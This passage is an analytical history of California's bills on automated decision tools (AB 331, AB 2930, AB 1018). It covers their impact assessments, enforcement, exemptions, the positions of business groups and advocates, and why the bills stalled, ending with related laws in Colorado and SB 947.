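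The privacy committee's staff counted 19 trade associations against the bill, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. Eighteen signed the Chamber's April 4 letter, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), and the California Apartment Association opposed the bill separately. Staff addressed most of the Chamber's points, often by suggesting that Bauer-Kahan consider a change.

The Chamber complained that nobody could tell whether one violation meant a missing assessment, a single omission in an assessment, or that omission counted once for every person the tool affected. AB 331's penalty per violation was four times the $2,500 maximum that California's privacy law sets for an unintentional violation. Staff suggested a clearer definition. The April 13 text provided one for missing assessments by counting each day of use, but it did not settle whether an incomplete assessment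 counted as filed.

Staff answered the complaint that yearly assessments would burden small businesses by noting that the bill exempted most deployers with fewer than 25 employees. This was a fair answer for a small landlord but not for a small software company. The Chamber added that deployers might not understand the technology well enough to assess it. Staff pointed to the documents developers had to hand over and suggested Bauer-Kahan might require more of them.

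The Chamber's best example was an emergency room that has to notify patients before using software to decide whom to treat first. Staff conceded that the bill might need an exception for emergencies, but the April 19 text still didn't have one. The Chamber also warned that patients might opt out of the triage software. This was less convincing, since patients could opt out only if software alone made the decision and an alternative was feasible.

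Another dispute was over who could read the assessments. The Chamber feared that the assessments would become "litigation bait" and wanted the bill to exempt them from public records requests and limit sharing between agencies. Staff answered that secrecy could leave the public and the state less able to respond to harmful tools, and asked Bauer-Kahan to weigh the two concerns. Both were reasonable. If a company admitted a disparate impact in its assessment, the admission would help a rejected applicant prove a case, so companies would have a reason to write cautiously.

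Two state bodies were already working on related rules. The Civil Rights Council was drafting regulations on automated hiring, and the California Privacy Protection Agency had just finished taking preliminary comments on automated decisions. The Chamber expected the bill to conflict with these rules, and staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan clarify the boundary between them. The Chamber had made a similar argument against AB 13, but it was stronger against AB 331 because that bill covered many of the same businesses as the agencies' rules.

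The Chamber also argued that too much regulation would discourage tools that could reduce human bias. Staff didn't answer this directly. They agreed that automated tools are often useful, citing breast cancer screening software that had raised detection by 13% in a Hungarian clinic, but warned against assuming that computers are objective. Bauer-Kahan told the committee that the first versions of most tools would probably discriminate and that assessments would help developers fix them. Neither the Chamber nor the staff estimated how many companies would give up useful tools because of the bill.

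The Apartment Association wanted the bill to exempt rental housing. It argued that landlords would have no objective way to judge applicants who opted out of credit and eviction reports. This probably overstated the problem, because applicants would have had no right to opt out if the landlord had a manager weigh the reports along with other evidence.

### How AB 331 ended

The privacy committee approved the bill on April 11 and the Judiciary Committee on April 18, each by 8 votes to 3. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where its cost became an issue. The Civil Rights Department estimated that it would need 45 to 60 permanent employees, at $17 million to $20 million a year, to receive the assessments and handle fines. It warned that it could not reliably estimate how many organizations would file assessments. The committee's staff expected significant revenue from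 fines but gave no figure.

The Appropriations Committee placed AB 331 on its suspense file on May 17, 2023, and held it there the next day. The bill's history lists no reason. The cost or the opposition from business could explain the decision.

Capitol Weekly's *AB 331* describes the remaining disagreement over enforcement. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, which had signed the Chamber's letter, said that enforcement by the Attorney General would be fine but that private suits would let people make a living from the law. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that without strong enforcement a bill is "just a lot of pretty words". Bauer-Kahan wanted strong enforcement but was willing to negotiate what form it took.

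Under the California constitution, a bill introduced in the first year of a session dies unless it passes its first house by January 31 of the second year. AB 331 missed that deadline, and the last action in its history came on February 1, 2024, when the committee filed it with the Assembly's Chief Clerk. Two weeks later, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930, a similar bill that was also author-sponsored, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024).

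## AB 2930 (2024): the Institute's support, the final narrowing and what followed

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024. The bill kept AB 331's impact assessments, notices and ban on discriminatory tools, but dropped the provision allowing individuals to sue. It left enforcement to the Attorney General, local public attorneys and, after an April amendment, the Civil Rights Department. In cases of discrimination, a court could have imposed a penalty of $25,000 per violation.

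Companies also no longer had to file their assessments, but they had to keep them and hand them over within seven days if the Civil Rights Department asked. This would probably have been cheaper than AB 331's system, for which the department had wanted at least 45 employees, but the state would have seen an assessment only if it had a reason to request it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also pointed out that the department could not share an assessment with the public attorneys who were supposed to bring cases. Bauer-Kahan fixed this in April and extended the time companies had to keep assessments from two years to five.

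### Which tools the bill covered

At first AB 2930, like AB 331, covered software only if it made a decision or was a "controlling factor" in one. Several groups told Bauer-Kahan that this threshold was too high, and in April she changed the wording to "substantial factor". By late June the bill defined a substantial factor as any element "capable of altering the outcome" of the decision-making process.

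Suppose a bank scores loan applications out of 100 and lends to anyone who reaches 60. Software that predicts the risk of default supplies up to 20 points, and a loan officer who reviews income and debts supplies up to 80. One applicant gets 35 points from the officer and 5 from the software. Even a perfect software score would have raised the total only to 55, so the software did not control this decision. Under the original wording, the bank could have argued that it owed this applicant no notice. Under the new wording, the test is whether the software can change the outcome of the bank's process. It can, because it decides the result for anyone who gets between 40 and 59 points from the officer, so the bank would probably have had to notify every applicant.

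The change also made it harder for a company to avoid the bill by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. But, as under AB 331, that approval might still have let the company refuse a person's request for a different process.

By June, Bauer-Kahan had also dropped the requirement that a tool be specifically marketed or modified for consequential decisions. The hospital system that used a cost forecast to choose patients could therefore no longer have argued that the forecast was designed for something else.

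### Unlawful discrimination and the duty to reduce risk

AB 331 and the early versions of AB 2930 defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact, which businesses complained was unclear. In June Bauer-Kahan replaced that definition with "unlawful discrimination", meaning conduct that already violated the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the Fair Employment and Housing Act or another state or federal law. Companies could then have looked to past cases for guidance. But AB 2930 would have allowed practices that unintentionally harmed one group wherever existing law allowed them. The bill would mainly have made companies look for discrimination and tell people about their software.

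The June text also barred a deployer from using a tool if its assessment identified a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination, until the deployer had mitigated that risk. A developer could not offer such a tool to customers. For example, if a tenant-screening company found that it was unlawfully lowering Black applicants' scores by counting eviction cases that tenants had won, it would have had to remove those cases, or reduce the harm in some other way, before selling the score.

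This duty went further than writing the risk down, but it depended on the company's own assessment. The bill still required no outside audit, so a company that tested carelessly could have kept selling a tool that a more careful rival would have had to withdraw.

### Concessions to business

The threshold for small deployers rose from 25 employees to 55, with the same exception for widely used tools. The landlord with 30 employees in the AB 331 example would usually have been exempt. Larger deployers could skip their own assessment if they used the tool unmodified and as its developer intended, and if the developer had done its own assessment and passed on the required documents. This left the assessment to the company that knew the software best, but a score can be fair to one landlord's applicants and unfair to another's, and the developer might not have tested for that.

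Bauer-Kahan also exempted all assessments given to the state from public records requests, as the California Chamber of Commerce had wanted. Previously only trade secrets were exempt.

Another June amendment expanded an exemption for cybersecurity technology to include technology designed to detect fraud or "any illegal activity". Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, was designed to detect fraud, so a similar system in California might have been exempt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested copying Colorado's law, which withdraws a similar exemption when the technology plays a substantial part in a consequential decision. The privacy agency's staff also wanted a narrower exemption, according to a July 11 memo to the agency's board, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024).

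### The Institute's move to full support

At first, the Greenlining Institute would support AB 2930 only if Bauer-Kahan amended it. The Assembly committee's analysis of April 16 lists it among 16 organizations with that position. A coalition that included TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and SEIU California, a labor union, asked for five changes. The coalition had won some of them by July 2, when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill.

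| What the coalition wanted | Result by July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Stop companies from avoiding the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the software's advice | Mostly won, through the "substantial factor" test |
| Leave out worker management and other matters of ongoing employment | Not won; the bill still covered pay, promotion and firing |
| Give people better notices and explanations | Won |
| Require independent auditors, and make companies assess and mitigate all forms of discrimination | No auditors, but companies had to mitigate risks they identified |
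| Provide adequate enforcement without weakening existing laws | Partly won; the Civil Rights Department could sue and existing rights remained, but the bill gave individuals no right to sue |

Unlike AB 331, the June version of AB 2930 required a landlord to explain the main factors behind a rejection and the software's role in it, and to let the applicant correct wrong personal data. The explanation requirement addressed one of the Institute's oldest complaints, that rejected people may never learn why they were rejected. Someone rejected because of another person's eviction record could have found the mistake and asked the landlord to fix it.

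The coalition had wanted ongoing employment left out of the bill because other laws already covered it, employers have unusual power over workers, and software can harm workers in ways other than discrimination. The California Nurses Association was still asking for this exclusion in July.

The Senate committee's staff credited the recent amendments with moving several groups to full support. The committee's July analysis lists the Institute as a supporter. Consumer Reports, which also moved to full support, praised the new explanations and the ban on using tools that posed a reasonable risk, but still wanted a stronger bill.

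In their letter of support, the Institute, Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and others argued that automated decision tools had long affected people's access to housing, jobs and credit, and that their harms were well documented. They called the bill "common-sense guardrails". It would require companies to test for discrimination before selling or using a tool and to fix what they found, and it would give consumers notices, explanations and a chance to correct errors.

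One of the letter's examples was software said to predict wrongly that Black defendants were twice as likely as White defendants to reoffend. This probably refers to ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, but it misstates the finding. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the study found that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk. The example still supports the letter's case for testing, because comparing errors by race exposed the problem. But AB 2930, like AB 331, apparently did not require any particular statistical test.

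### A divided opposition

Google argued that "unjustified" discrimination was a new legal concept, and that the bill would hold software to a different standard than people. It asked Bauer-Kahan to replace "unjustified" with "unlawful" and "contributes to" with "results in". She made only the first change. Google had said that even a definition tied to existing law would cause confusion, because the bill would add a second way of enforcing the same rules. It would accept penalties for companies that failed to do assessments, as long as existing law dealt with the discrimination itself.

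The new definition addressed much of the complaint about two standards. But the bill would still have required a company to stop using risky software, without imposing a similar duty when its managers posed the same risk. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since one program can score applicants for many employers at once, and a company can check it for bias by rerunning it on the same applications, which is hard to do with a manager.

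Health care, finance and insurance groups each asked for an exemption, saying that other laws already regulated them. TechNet had made this argument for banks in April, while conceding that the existing rules "may not expressly address AI". The Senate committee's staff replied that AB 2930 would leave every other law in place. The bill would therefore not weaken existing protections, but the staff's reply did not address the complaint about duplicated work. The groups would have had a stronger case for an exemption if they had shown that existing rules already required them to compare results by race and sex.

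The privacy agency's staff also worried about duplication, because the agency was drafting its own rules on risk assessments, notices and opt-outs. Mahoney warned that two overlapping sets of requirements would confuse businesses. Staff recommended supporting the bill if the agency could enforce it and if the bill accepted assessments done under another law that met the same requirements. They also wanted people to be able to opt out when software played a substantial role in a decision, even if a person made the final choice, which would have covered decisions where that person only rubber-stamped the software's output.

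The bill covered only tools used in consequential decisions, which are already a high-risk group, although the Consumer Technology Association objected that companies would have to assess "any" tool, whatever its risk. But within that group, software that played a small part in a loan decision could have needed the same kind of assessment as software that made the decision alone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the bill a "one-size-fits all solution". It thought there might be common principles for judging automated decisions, but that the right standards depended heavily on context. This is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to AB 2930, which mostly let companies decide how to test. ACLU California Action also opposed the bill, but the Senate analyses do not give its reasons.

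Technology companies were divided as well. In April Microsoft backed the bill, saying that not all organizations would adopt responsible practices voluntarily. Workday, a business software company, called a "wait and see" approach unworkable. Neither company is on the Senate committee's July list of supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the bill in April, is not on the July list of opponents. The analysis does not explain these absences, and they do not prove that anyone changed position.

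### How AB 2930 ended

The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14 on May 21. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 2 on July 2, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 4 to 2 on August 15. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), the Appropriations Committee expected "unknown, potentially significant" yearly costs for the Civil Rights Department. It gave no total because nobody knew how many systems the bill would cover or how many people would complain. The department would have needed skilled investigators, lawyers, and outside experts in technology and statistics.

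The final version, dated August 28, was much narrower. It dropped housing, lending, health care and education, leaving employment as the only area covered among private services and opportunities. The text still mentioned government benefits and penalties, but its definitions of developer and deployer no longer listed public agencies, so a state benefits office might not have had to comply. Only the Civil Rights Department could sue. The bill now used the term "automated decision system" and based its definition on the one in AB 302, the inventory law that the Institute had sponsored.

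After the narrowing, the bill mostly covered employment, though the coalition had asked Bauer-Kahan in April to take ongoing employment out of it. The Institute also lost the bill's coverage of housing and lending, the areas most closely tied to redlining. The Senate's August 28 analysis still lists the Institute as a supporter, but quotes the coalition's earlier letter, so it is unclear whether the Institute had considered the new text. The same analysis still lists banks, insurers and hospitals as opponents, though the bill would now have affected them mainly as employers.

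The Senate never voted on this version. On August 31, Senator Thomas Umberg, who had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee, had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930*. He did so about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). Lawmakers could not agree on a final text, according to *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature* (2024), by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Even if the Senate had passed the bill that night, the Assembly would have had to vote again on the Senate's changes.

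### After AB 2930

In 2025 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018, which again covered housing, health care, lending and government benefits as well as jobs. SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored it. The Greenlining Institute's *Comment Letter || AB 1018, The Automated Decisions Safety Act* supports the bill for its testing requirements and its rights to explanations, corrections and appeals. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16, but Bauer-Kahan paused it that September to negotiate with the governor's office and, as CalMatters (2025) reported, more than 70 opponents.

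The August 2026 amendments removed the impact assessments. The last text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, would mainly have required developers to give deployers instructions and technical information. People would still have received notices and a chance to appeal. CalMatters' *AB 1018* shows no Senate floor vote before the two-year session ended on August 31, so the bill appears to have died.

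The Civil Rights Council and the privacy agency could make rules without a new bill. The privacy agency's March 2024 draft required larger businesses to assess risks, notify people before using software for significant decisions and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

On May 17, 2024, Colorado's governor signed a broader law that, according to Bloomberg Law, Bauer-Kahan's efforts helped inspire. As signed, it required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

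California later passed a narrower law on workplace decisions. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. The state's labor federation sponsored it and CalChamber was its leading opponent, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that employers may not discipline or fire someone based solely on a system's output. An employer that relies primarily on the output must have a person corroborate it and must notify the worker. The EFF, which had opposed AB 2930 as too broad, counted SB 947 among the year's wins, according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026).
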